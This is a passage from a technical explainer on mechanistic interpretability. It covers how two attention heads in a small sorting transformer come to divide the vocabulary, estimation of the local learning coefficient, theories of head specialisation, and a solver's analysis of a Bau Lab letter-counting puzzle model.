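A threshold may still exist in some other statistic of the data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves thresholds of this kind for whether a transformer learns a shortcut based on position or an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The outcome depends on a measure of the training distribution's diversity. Widening the distribution can increase this measure, but so can shifting a narrow distribution towards larger values. In the sorting task, a statistic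 closer to the difficulty of ranking the candidates might predict the outcome better than the mean and variance of the gaps.

Any such statistic could only predict the outcome for models trained from scratch, since the retraining runs showed that earlier data matter too.

### A vocabulary of 202, and lists of three

The dataset with a vocabulary of 202 has by far the largest variance, 265.8, so a model trained on it should clearly split the vocabulary between its heads. At step 2,420 it did, and its heads looked much like the baseline's. Later in training, Urdshals and Urdshals saw a pattern of squares form in the QK circuit, with edges that didn't always match the boundaries of the ranges. The loss fell slightly, and head 2's OV diagonal became positive for every number.

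They still class the model as split, but that is hard to defend for the end of training. By then, both heads copy the numbers in head 1's ranges, unless head 2's entries there are negligible.

The claim that the product of gap and gradient stays nearly constant over an order of magnitude also depends on this model, whose ranges are in doubt. Without it, the mean gaps of the splitting models reach only 10.7. The vocabulary size might also affect how the heads divide the numbers. In the baseline, 52 tokens share a residual stream of 96 dimensions, so each token could have a direction of its own. That is impossible with 202 tokens, and less precise copying might be a reason for both heads to contribute to the same numbers.

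Lists of three numbers are the exception at the top of the scale. Their variance is 93.5, well above that of lists of four, which lead to splitting. Yet Urdshals and Urdshals put this model in the same separate class as the one trained on lists with swapped neighbours, because its heads also have opposite OV circuits but different QK circuits. Lists this short need very little ranking. Only two larger numbers remain after the first sorted number, and only one after the second, so any attention to a larger number then finds the right answer. A third of the predictions that count towards the loss are made at the separator, compared with a tenth in the baseline, and the gap between neighbours plays no direct part in choosing the smallest number of a list.

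## Whether the divided solution is simpler

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that two heads with separate ranges are a simpler solution than two heads with overlapping ranges, because the local learning coefficient (LLC) falls as the division forms. The solution isn't simpler in the sense of having fewer weights, since the attention layer's count stays at 36,864. They also argue that training reaches the simpler solution even without weight decay, and they take this as a sign that neural networks naturally tend toward simple solutions.

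### Counting the weights that work almost as well

If many small changes to a trained network's weights leave its loss nearly the same, the weights don't have to be specified very precisely, and the solution is simple in that sense. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this idea into a number. They take a small ball around a minimum of the loss and measure the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of all weight settings in it whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, this volume behaves like

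$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $m$ is a positive whole number. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. When $m$ is 1, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify weights with half the error.

Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights each. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is a round bowl. The settings within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is much flatter, because it is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings within $\varepsilon$ cover an area of

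$$8\,\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$$

and since the first term dominates for small $\varepsilon$, $\lambda = 1/4$. At a tolerance of 0.01, the bowl's area is 0.031 and the flat loss's is 2.13, out of a possible 4. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 makes the bowl's area 100 times smaller but the flat one's only 2.8 times smaller.

When the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, which would be over 18,000 for the sorting model's attention layer. Neural networks have a lower $\lambda$ because many changes to their weights have little or no effect on the output.

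The LLC doesn't measure steepness. The loss $100(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is a much narrower bowl than $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, but the area where the loss is below $\varepsilon$ still shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is still 1. Urdshals and Urdshals describe basins with a high LLC as narrow, which is only loosely right.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

For a transformer, nobody can calculate this volume directly, so researchers sample weights near the trained ones. They start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step combines the gradient of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$, whose strength is called $\gamma$. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is then

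$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{mean loss of the samples} - \text{loss at } w^*\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

where $n$ is the sample size. If random changes hardly raise the loss, the estimate is low.

Urdshals and Urdshals use their batch size of 512 for $n$ in most runs, which makes $n\beta$ about 82. If the samples' mean loss is 0.5 higher than the trained model's, the estimate is 41. The trained baseline's loss is about 0.04, so any estimate above roughly 3 means the sampled weights average more than twice that loss. The estimate therefore describes a fairly wide neighbourhood, although the definition is about vanishingly small tolerances.

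Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and have a known exact LLC. Their estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For transformers, there is no exact value to check against, so Urdshals and Urdshals trust the order of the estimates at different points in training more than the values themselves. They attribute this position to Lau and colleagues, whose advice is a little narrower. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing models that share a context, such as networks that differ only in their learning rate. Checkpoints from a single run seem to meet this condition if the sampling settings stay the same. However, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training isn't at one.

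### What the LLC and Circuit Rank do during training

In the baseline run, the LLC rises while the model learns to sort, levels off, and then drops moderately as the heads divide the numbers. It drops further when the model trains on closely spaced lists. This further drop is more closely associated with the shrinking of head 1's ranges than with copy suppression. It ends just as the negative diagonal begins to form, and the three-head run shows no such drop when a head switches to suppression.

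Urdshals and Urdshals also track Circuit Rank, the sum of the matrix ranks of all QK and OV circuits. It is 192 in an untrained two-head model. In the baseline run, Circuit Rank falls along with the LLC, but in several other runs the two measures disagree.

| Run | LLC | Circuit Rank | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Moderate fall | Falls | Divide the numbers |
| One head | Slight fall | Falls | The OV circuit develops stripes |
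| No weight decay | Large fall | Constant | Divide the numbers, clearly only below about 20 |
| No layer normalisation | Falls late | Collapses early | Divide the numbers long after the rank collapses |
| Neither | Falls after an early peak | Constant | Partly divide the numbers below about 20 |
| Some neighbours swapped in the sorted lists | No fall | Falls | Develop opposite OV circuits |
| Vocabulary of 202, late in training | No fall | Small fall | One head comes to copy every number |

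The run without layer normalisation shows that rank can be misleading. Between steps 71 and 348, its Circuit Rank drops sharply and its circuits settle into a very regular pattern, which Urdshals and Urdshals compare to a dipole. Measured by rank, the model has become much simpler, but its accuracy is only 20%, about what a model with no attention could reach.

The LLC of the same model peaks between steps 18,298 and 27,194, then falls as the loss drops strongly on both the original and the closely spaced lists. In the text, Urdshals and Urdshals link this fall to the heads dividing the numbers, although a figure caption describes the division as visible both before and after the fall. The model never reaches 100% accuracy, and they suspect that weight decay pushes its circuits into low-rank patterns before the circuits have learned to sort. The run with neither layer normalisation nor weight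 decay supports this, because it skips the low-rank phase and has circuits that can sort by step 391.

Rank can also be too high, because it counts a component with a tiny singular value the same as a strong one. Without weight decay, little drives the weak components to zero. This may be why Circuit Rank stays constant in that run even though the circuits change considerably.

The LLC is more useful because it depends on how changes to the weights affect the loss. Urdshals and Urdshals treat a fall in the LLC as a sign that a solution is both simpler and good at the task. But the LLC is also low at the start of training, before the model can sort, so a low value doesn't guarantee good performance either, and only the loss can show how well the model performs.

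### Does training prefer simplicity?

The main evidence that the model simplifies without explicit pressure to do so is the run without weight decay. This model can sort by step 133. Between steps 1,985 and 10,066, its LLC drops substantially, its heads divide the numbers between them and its loss falls. Its circuits are noisier than the baseline's, and the division is clear only for numbers below about 20. Even so, it reaches the lowest loss of all the models, and its loss is only about 0.01 on the closely spaced lists, which it never trained on. In the model without weight decay or layer normalisation, the LLC also falls and the heads partly divide the numbers, though according to the 2024 post the LLC rises slightly again after step 10,000.

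These runs show that the LLC can fall without weight decay, but they don't rule out other influences. Urdshals and Urdshals noted in 2024 that the Adam optimiser still has some regularising effect. Lau and colleagues found similar effects when they trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, with stochastic gradient descent. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC and higher test accuracy. We could still call the fall in the LLC a natural preference of neural networks, but that preference would depend on the optimiser and its settings. Training the sorting model with different batch sizes and learning rates would show how much it depends on them.

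The loss offers a plainer explanation. In the runs with and without weight decay, it falls while the heads divide the numbers, so training could reach the divided solution just because that solution predicts better. Singular learning theory, the statistical theory behind the LLC, allows a rough comparison of the two effects. A Bayesian learner with $n$ examples gives more probability to regions of weights with a lower value of

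$$n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

where $L_n$ is the mean loss per example. With the sorting model's 1.5 million training predictions, lowering the loss by just 0.001 per prediction reduces the first term by 1,500, and the LLC would have to fall by about 126 to reduce the second term by as much. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, but it follows the loss even more directly.

A preference for simplicity would be easier to see if the LLC fell while the model's performance on its training data stayed the same. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained small networks on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. The networks soon fit their training examples but only much later became accurate on new ones. During the delay, the LLC rose and then fell, while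 training accuracy hardly changed. They interpret this as a move from memorising to a simpler general rule. They caution that their theory concerns which solution a Bayesian learner prefers and doesn't describe how gradient descent reaches it.

The sorting model has no such delay, since its training and validation losses are the same throughout. It therefore can't be evidence that simplification helps a model generalise to new lists of the same kind.

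### Does dividing the numbers cause the fall?

Urdshals and Urdshals report that a drop in the LLC always accompanies vocabulary splitting. In their 2024 post, they found it intuitive that the splitting causes the drop but acknowledged having no conclusive evidence.

The one-head model has no second head to share the numbers with, yet its LLC also falls slightly at about the same point in training, when stripes form in its OV circuit. Part of the fall in the two-head model may therefore come from similar changes within each head rather than from dividing the numbers. The four-head model is another reason to doubt that the divided solution is simpler, because its LLC drops slightly late in training as one head comes to copy every number and the division weakens.

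In theory, too, dividing the numbers need not lower the LLC. Suppose both heads attend identically, and their copying strengths for some number, $a_1$ and $a_2$, have to add up to 1. The loss

$$(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$$

is zero along a whole line, and $\lambda$ is 1/2 everywhere on it. It makes no difference whether each head supplies half of the copying or one head supplies all of it.

This example leaves out differences in attention and the fact that each OV circuit is a product of matrices. For some simpler models built from products of matrices, mathematicians have derived exact formulas in which the learning coefficient depends on the rank. Dividing the tokens halved the combined rank of the OV circuits in the earlier four-token example. Division could therefore lower the LLC by reducing the rank, but nobody has shown this in the sorting model.

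Training a model whose two heads must share one OV circuit could help show whether the division causes the fall in LLC, because those heads could not divide the numbers between them. If the model's LLC still fell as much as the baseline's, the division would probably not be the cause.

### Simple, but only for the training lists

The model with copy suppression is considerably simpler than the baseline, as measured by the LLC. Its loss on the lists it did not train on is also much higher than the baseline's loss on closely spaced lists. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that it has learned a simpler solution specialised for small gaps.

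That is consistent with the theory, in which a low value predicts a small error on new lists of the same kind but doesn't directly predict the error on other kinds. But it fits poorly with their broader conclusion that neural networks are biased towards solutions that are both simpler and more general. In the model with copy suppression, the simpler solution is the less general one. Weight decay doesn't clearly make solutions more general here either, since the model without it did better on the closely spaced lists.

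The comparison between these two models is also less secure than a comparison within one run. Urdshals and Urdshals used different lists, step sizes and values of $\gamma$ for them. The effect of $\gamma$ is easy to work out for a bowl-shaped loss, where a direction with curvature $h$ adds

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. If $h$ is 1, this is 0.30 with the baseline's $\gamma$ of 56 and 0.36 with the other model's $\gamma$ of 32. The weaker pull should therefore raise the suppressing model's estimate, so it can't explain why that estimate is lower. The different lists and step sizes still could.

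*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that researchers can compare differently trained models directly if they use the same loss function for every estimate and the models are near a minimum of that loss. This should be possible here, because the suppressing model kept its arrangement when Urdshals and Urdshals trained it further on the original lists. Measuring that retrained model and the baseline on the original lists with the same settings would be a fairer test of which arrangement is simpler.

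### How reliable the estimates are

Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of a single trained model with different sampling settings, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that comparisons are meaningful only if the settings stay fixed. Urdshals and Urdshals took the sensible precaution of looking for settings where small changes made little difference to the estimate, but such settings may not always exist. In Cullen and colleagues' experiment, the logarithm of the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$, with no obvious stable region.

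The order of the estimates can also be wrong. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five sampling methods on deep linear networks with known LLCs. Plain SGLD, which Urdshals and Urdshals used, was sensitive to the step size. At step sizes where its average error was close to zero, many runs diverged. Two methods that adapt the step size for each weight ranked the networks correctly over a wider range of settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on an attention head in a four-layer language model. One adaptive method gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not. SGLD could also return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious warning.

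They also found that SGLD consistently underestimates the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, where unusually many changes to the weights have no effect, but is accurate at more typical ones. If this is also true of transformers, a real simplification would look larger than it is. The estimated LLC could even drop slightly when the true LLC stays the same. This possibility matters most for small changes like the one in the one-head model.

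*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) compared LLC estimates with measures that need less compute, before and after a transition in training. The other measures separated the two periods clearly in both setups. The LLC did so in one setup, but in the other the difference was only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.05). A large, lasting fall in the LLC, as in the sorting model without weight decay, is therefore better evidence than a small one. Repeating the result with an adaptive sampler and several seeds would make it more convincing.

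### Measuring one head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the LLC to single heads, because the LLC of a whole model doesn't show which head became simpler. They vary only one head's weights during sampling. They can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the full training data. With both changes, the refined LLC indicates how much information a head holds about that kind of data.

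Wang and colleagues applied this to a two-layer, attention-only language model. The heads' refined LLCs followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. The researchers grouped the heads by the shape of these curves, and the groups matched the functions they had separately identified for the heads. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated sequence, had lower refined LLCs than heads that had memorised many common token combinations.

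Two induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, had almost the same refined LLC on the full training data, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head in turn. The predictions that worsened most without the higher-value head tended to involve punctuation and special characters, as one would expect of a head partly specialised for code.

Urdshals and Urdshals cite this work but report the LLC only for whole models, and nobody seems to have published refined LLCs for sorting heads. The baseline would suit this measurement well. If its heads have specialised, each head's refined LLC should be higher when the answer is in its own ranges than when it is in the other head's. The lower values need not be zero, because a head that doesn't copy the answer still has to avoid promoting a wrong one. Repeating the measurement at earlier checkpoints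 would show whether the LLC falls because each head loses information about the numbers the other head takes over.

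## Why heads that start alike come to differ

The two heads of the sorting model have matrices of the same shape and read the same input, so something during training must make them copy different ranges.

### Swapping two heads

If we swap all four matrices of head 1 with those of head 2, the model computes exactly the same function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows formally that permuting the heads only reorders the terms of a sum. Every split solution therefore has a counterpart with the same loss in which the two heads' ranges are swapped. Which of the two a run reaches depends on its starting weights.

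The symmetry also holds during training. If both heads started with identical weights, every batch would give them identical gradients, and Adam would update them identically. They would never divide the numbers unless something like dropout treated them differently. Any division therefore has to grow from differences in the heads' random starting weights. Swapping those weights between the heads and keeping the same batches would give the same trained model with the heads' roles swapped.

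According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), apart from exceptional weight settings, the only other weight changes that preserve an attention layer's output are those within a head that cancel out in its QK and OV products. In one such exceptional setting, described earlier, two heads with the same QK circuit can trade copying strength freely, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also points out. Heads that overlap and attend similarly are close to this case, so the loss barely determines how they share the copying.

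### Learning together, then separating

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová study a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of tokens that are random noise vectors, and one token, at a random position, also contains a signal. The attention layer has to output that token. Each head has a single trainable vector, scores every token by its dot product with that vector, and averages the tokens using the softmax of the scores as weights. The layer then averages the heads' outputs equally.

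In one version, the signal has two parts. The first points in the same direction in every sequence, while the second flips its sign at random between sequences. Two heads first move towards the constant direction, which helps on every sequence. Moving towards one sign of the second part would help on half the sequences and hurt on the other half, so it lowers the loss by almost nothing at first. The loss falls if the heads move towards opposite signs, but only slightly while the movements are small. The small initial differences between the heads' weights therefore grow slowly, until one head detects the positive sign and the other the negative.

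In a simulation with 10,000-dimensional tokens, the heads began to learn the constant direction at a training time of about 1 and separated at about 10. The delay grows slowly with the dimension $D$. A random starting vector has a component of about $1/\sqrt{D}$ along the flipping direction, and because this component grows exponentially, it reaches a fixed size in a time proportional to $\log D$. Going from 10,000 to a million dimensions would lengthen the delay by about half. Sagitova and colleagues prove the logarithmic growth for a weak constant signal and small starting weights, but they only conjecture that the separation becomes perfectly sharp as $D$ grows.

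When the signal varies along several directions, the heads learn the strongest first and the weaker ones later. Some heads start on the wrong side and cross over, which makes the final division more even. With three directions and eight heads, the heads learned the eight possible combinations of signs rather than one direction each.

A head can stay redundant if the signal takes fewer distinct values than there are heads. Sagitova and colleagues also studied a variant of softmax that normalises all heads together. In this variant, one head per possible signal value is enough to reach the lowest achievable error, and extra heads don't reduce it further. With ordinary softmax, a head that doesn't match the current signal adds noise because it must attend to something. Permanently scaling down its output doesn't solve this, because the next sequence may contain the signal it detects.

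*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes something closer to the sorting model's overlapping stage. Its heads all follow the strongest feature at first, and then one moves towards the next feature. As it moves, that head can divide its attention between the two features in many proportions that all give the same predictions. It still moves fully to the new feature, provided it began with some attention on other positions. An overlap can therefore disappear even when losing it doesn't change the predictions.

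### How much data specialised heads need

A model that trains longer on fresh data also sees more examples, so a late division could reflect either training time or the amount of data. To separate the two, Catteau and colleagues worked out which weights minimise the regularised loss on the same single-location task with a training set of fixed size. The result depends on the ratio of the number of sequences to the token dimension. With two heads and a flipping signal, both heads have the same attention pattern when this ratio is below a threshold. Above it, they detect opposite signs and the test error falls.

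Weak regularisation adds an intermediate stage, in which the heads differ because they have fitted chance patterns in the training set, and they haven't yet learned the flipping signal. A difference between heads therefore doesn't show that they have specialised usefully. When there are several signals of different strengths, the heads pass a series of thresholds, and each weaker signal needs more data. The calculation relies on replica symmetry, an assumption from statistical physics that Catteau and colleagues don't prove for this model, but their simulations agree with the calculation in the cases they tested.

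Catteau and colleagues also trained small BERT language models from scratch on fixed datasets of different sizes. Heads whose attention links words to their grammatical parents emerged over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, along with abrupt changes in the learning curves. This resembles the theory, but experiments on finite models can't establish a mathematically sharp transition. They also evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, whereas the theory describes a minimum of the training loss.

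In one limit of the single-location model, the curvature of the loss along the strongest signal determines both the data threshold and the delay during training. After rescaling, each equals one divided by that curvature. A sudden change during training can therefore reflect how much data the specialised solution needs.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives data thresholds for an earlier step, when copying first appears. In its copy task, a layer goes from attending uniformly to attending to the token that predicts the next one. This helps explain how a copying head forms, but not how two such heads divide the vocabulary.

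The heads in the single-location model divide signal directions, not ranges of tokens. They have no OV circuits of their own, so they can differ only in where they attend. In the sorting model, the OV circuits divided first and the QK circuits adjusted later. In each model, the heads first learn something they both use and only later divide.

The numerical thresholds don't apply to sorting. Training the baseline on fewer or more than 150,000 lists would show whether splitting has a data threshold too. The intermediate stage, where heads fit chance patterns in the training set, is unlikely to explain splitting, because Urdshals and Urdshals saw no difference between training and validation loss.

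### What weight decay penalises

Weight decay may seem to be what makes the heads divide, because the combined rank of their circuits falls at about the same time. But weight decay acts on the singular values of each QK and OV product, not on the rank. Their sum is called the nuclear norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, and for an OV product it is bounded by the squared entries that weight decay penalises:

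$$\lVert W_V W_O\rVert_* \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert W_V\rVert^2 + \lVert W_O\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the factors are single numbers whose product has to be 6, the right-hand side is 18.5 for 6 and 1, and 6.5 for 3 and 2. The right-hand side is smallest when both factors are $\sqrt{6}$, where it equals the product. The corresponding balance condition for matrices is $W_V^T W_V = W_O W_O^T$.

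Kobayashi and colleagues proved that local minima under the squared penalty match local minima under the nuclear norm, given the same limit on rank. In idealised continuous training, the gap between the two penalties closes exponentially fast. For Adam with weight decay, the equivalence holds only under simplifying assumptions, but the factors approached balance in their experiments. The factors were also nearly balanced in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model.

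### Two heads and 40 tokens

The four-token example compared the arrangements by the singular values of their OV circuits. With a larger example, we can also check whether any other division could do better. Suppose two heads attend identically and together have to copy each of 40 tokens with a total strength of 10. All OV entries off the diagonal are zero, and the factors are balanced. The embedding and unembedding are fixed and orthonormal, so they don't change the singular values, and these equal the absolute values of the diagonal entries. The figures are invented, and neither Kobayashi and colleagues nor Urdshals and Urdshals make this calculation.

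| Arrangement | Head 1 | Head 2 | OV penalty | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 5 for all 40 tokens | 5 for all 40 tokens | 400 | 80 |
| Splitting | 10 for 20 tokens | 10 for the other 20 | 400 | 40 |
| One head | 10 for all 40 tokens | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| Opposed heads | 12 for all 40 tokens | −2 for all 40 tokens | 560 | 80 |

As in the four-token example, splitting halves the combined rank without lowering the penalty, and only opposed heads have a higher penalty. As long as the heads attend identically, their OV circuits must add up to the same table. The nuclear norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the nuclear norms, so no division can lower the penalty below 400. The reason for splitting must therefore lie in attention or in the loss.

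In this example, gradient descent on the loss wouldn't divide the tokens between the heads either. With balanced factors and small steps, both heads' strengths for a token grow at the same percentage rate. If one head starts at 0.03 and the other at 0.01, they reach 7.5 and 2.5 when their total is 10, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1 and neither head's share disappears. Adam would probably make the shares more equal, since it evens out the step sizes. Two copying heads with the same attention pattern should therefore overlap in the tokens they copy, and they need different attention patterns to separate.

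### A penalty that can favour separate heads

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, discuss a penalty that treats attention and copying together. They were training a layer with many heads to imitate an attention layer of a language model, in the hope that each head would be easier to interpret. To keep the heads simple, they proposed penalising each one by

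$$\left[\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The update also notes that the squared entries of the factors can stand in for the nuclear norm, which is expensive to compute directly.

This penalty should separate independent skip-trigrams (rules such as "if the current token is A and B came earlier, predict C") into different heads. Suppose there are ten such rules, each with one QK component and one OV component of strength 1, and none of the components overlap. In a single head, the QK and OV nuclear norms are both 10, so with $\beta = 0.75$ the penalty is $100^{0.75}$, or about 32. Ten separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 10 in total. Separate heads have the lower total whenever $\beta$ is above 1/2.

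The upper limit on $\beta$ keeps an induction mechanism in one head. All of the mechanism's copying depends on the same attention pattern, so splitting its OV circuit between two heads would require the full QK circuit in both. This would multiply the penalty by $2^{1-\beta}$, which is more than 1 when $\beta$ is below 1.

Ordinary weight decay adds the two nuclear norms instead of multiplying them. For the ten rules, the sum is 20 whether they are in one head or in ten, so separating even completely independent rules does not change the penalty.

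The sorting task lies between independent rules and induction. A head can copy its own numbers without copying the rest, but it has to find them from many different current numbers. If every active head in the 40-token example has the same QK norm, the proposed penalty is the same for sharing and splitting, and lower for a single head. With $\beta = 0.75$, two split heads would have a lower penalty than one only if each head's QK norm were below about 79% of the single head's. Under weight decay, each head's norm would have to be below half of the single head's.

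Jermyn and colleagues call their results preliminary. They found some heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy, most likely because the training setup wasn't well optimised. They also designed the penalty to help analyse models that are already trained, so it doesn't describe how heads divide in ordinary training.

### How attention could drive the division

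Weight decay might still favour splitting the vocabulary over sharing it, because a head that handles only part of the vocabulary has fewer numbers to rank, and its QK circuit could rank them with smaller weights. But the baseline model's QK circuits changed only slightly when its heads began to divide the vocabulary, and heads also divide it without weight decay. Smaller QK weights could help to keep the vocabulary divided, but they don't explain well how the division starts.

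The loss could start the division between heads if attention and copying reinforce each other within a head. Suppose the right answer is 27, and a head puts attention $a$ on it and copies it with strength $c$, which adds $ac$ to its logit. Increasing $c$ by 1 adds $a$ to the logit, so stronger copying helps more in a head that attends more to 27. A small increase in the attention score of 27 adds $a(1-a)c$ per unit of score. When $a$ is 0.5, this is 1.5 for a head with a copying strength of 6 and 1.0 for a head with a strength of 4. Raising the attention score therefore helps more in the head that already copies 27 more strongly, so a small initial difference between the heads could grow.

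This feedback alone could give the heads any mixture of numbers, not just unbroken ranges. The ranges could arise because the model has to rank two nearby numbers by attention, which works best when the same head copies both.

Urdshals and Urdshals do not test this mechanism. One test would be to freeze the embedding and the QK matrices while the heads still overlap, and continue training the rest of the model. If the OV circuits still divided into ranges, the small existing differences in attention between heads would be enough to cause the division, without feedback from copying to attention.

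## Division by token in a counting model, and how to test for it

Urdshals and Urdshals inferred from the weights how their sorting heads divide the tokens. The heads in a small counting model from 2026 also divide the tokens between them, and part of the evidence comes from removing one head at a time and checking which inputs the model gets wrong.

The model comes from *Count Unique Tokens* (May 2026), a puzzle by Bau Lab, an interpretability research group at Northeastern University. The puzzle is part of the lab's monthly series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which was inspired by the McDougall challenges that produced the sorting model.

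The input is a start token (BOS), ten letters from a to j, and an answer token (ANS). At ANS, the model must predict how many different letters the input contains. For a, a, a, c, c, a, a, c, a, a, the answer is 2. The model has two attention layers with four heads each and a residual stream of width 32. It has no MLP layers, layer normalisation or positional embeddings. It has 9,600 parameters, which implies a head dimension of 8. On held-out inputs, it is 100% accurate for every count from 1 to 10.

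Eric Enouen analyzed the model in *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*. Bau Lab's pages list no official solution or winner, and no other analysis seems to be public, so this is one solver's account. Others can check it because the weights are public and Enouen links to his code.

### Four groups of letters

Counting different letters requires ignoring repeats, which attention makes easy here. Without positional embeddings, every copy of a letter gives a first-layer head the same key and value. If a head puts all its attention on the a's, its output is the same for one a as for six. A head that counts occurrences needs an output that changes with each repeat. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads in GPT-2 Small that count by attending broadly, with the start token as a sink for leftover attention. Each further occurrence then takes a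 little more attention from the start token.

According to Enouen, each of the four second-layer heads counts its own group of letters. He numbers the heads in each layer from 0.

| Letters | Second-layer head | What happens in the first layer | What the second-layer head does |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | b attends only to itself or BOS | Attends to b, or to BOS if there is no b |
| f | 1 | f attends mostly to itself | Attends to f, or to g, d or h if there is no f |
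| a, h, d, g | 2 | Each head passes one of these letters on to later positions | Reads a late position that records all of them |
| c, e, i, j | 3 | Each head passes one of these letters on to ANS | Attends less to BOS for each letter present |

The model detects b and f directly. In the first layer, no other letter attends to b and b picks up nothing from other letters, so its vector stays distinctive. Second-layer head 0 puts all its attention on b if the input contains one. Attending to b instead of BOS changes the head's output by about the amount needed to raise the predicted count by one. Head 1 treats f similarly, although f gives only 62% of its first-layer attention to itself and picks up some information about other letters. Enouen doesn't say where head 1 attends when the input contains none of f, g, d and h.

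The first-layer OV outputs accumulate for a, h, d and g, which Enouen calls anchors. Head 0 attends to a, head 1 to h, head 2 to d and head 3 to g. Once an anchor has appeared, every later letter except b and f puts all of the matching head's attention on it, and the head adds the anchor's OV output to the residual stream at the later letter's position. All four heads add to the same stream, so the last letter other than b or f has a record of every anchor in the input. Second-layer head 2 attends more to late positions, because their fuller records give them higher key scores, and it raises the count by one for each anchor recorded there.

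At ANS, the same four first-layer heads each attend to a different letter: head 0 to i, head 1 to j, head 2 to c and head 3 to e. Through these heads, each of these letters adds a vector to the second-layer query at ANS that points almost exactly opposite to the original query (cosine similarity about −0.98), so the query shrinks. As the number of these letters rises from zero to four, the score between the query and the key of BOS drops from 19.2 to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6, and second-layer head 3 attends less to BOS. Attending to BOS favours low counts, so each letter raises the prediction by about one.

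Enouen doesn't explain why the first of these drops is 7.6 and the others are 2.6 or 2.7. The model has no normalisation, so the first-layer outputs add up. If each letter affected only its own head, and the scores are averages over all choices of letters, the drops should be about equal. Perhaps the first letter also attracts some attention from the other three heads. Whatever the cause, a large first drop would be useful, because at a score of 19.2 BOS may get nearly all the attention, and a small drop would hardly change that.

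Each first-layer head thus serves two letters, one from each of the larger groups: a and i, h and j, d and c, g and e. Four heads with two destinations each cover eight letters, which may be why exactly two, b and f, are left for direct detection. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), which concerns a different task, distinguishes counting by comparing tokens with each other from counting with an inventory of the whole alphabet. Enouen's model is closer to the inventory, since every letter has its own route to the answer.

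### Ten letters through the model

The input a, c, a, b, c, h, a, h, c, b contains four different letters. This example isn't Enouen's, but his account implies what should happen.

In the first layer, the c in ninth place attends to the a's through head 0 and to the h's through head 1, so its position records both anchors, while the b after it records neither. ANS attends to the c's through head 2, which shrinks ANS's query and lowers the score of BOS to roughly 11.6. In the second layer, the heads contribute as follows.

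| Second-layer head | Where it attends | Letters it counts here | Contribution | Expected prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | b | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | h, because there is no f | None | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | The last c | a, h | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | BOS, but less than usual | c | 1 | 3 |

Head 2 attends to a `c` to count `a` and `h`. If it attended to the first `a` instead, it could read a record of at most one anchor, and the model would predict 3.

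### Removing a head

To test the division, Enouen replaced the output of one second-layer head at a time with its mean. He scored inputs that contained letters from the head's group separately from inputs that didn't. Accuracy fell to 0% when the letters were present and stayed at 100% when they were absent. The predicted count dropped by about the number of different letters from the group, as in the last column of the table above.

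This is strong evidence that the second layer divides the letters in this way. If two heads both counted some letter, removing one would probably not make the model fail on every input for that letter. If a head contributed to letters outside its group, removing it should lower accuracy on the remaining inputs.

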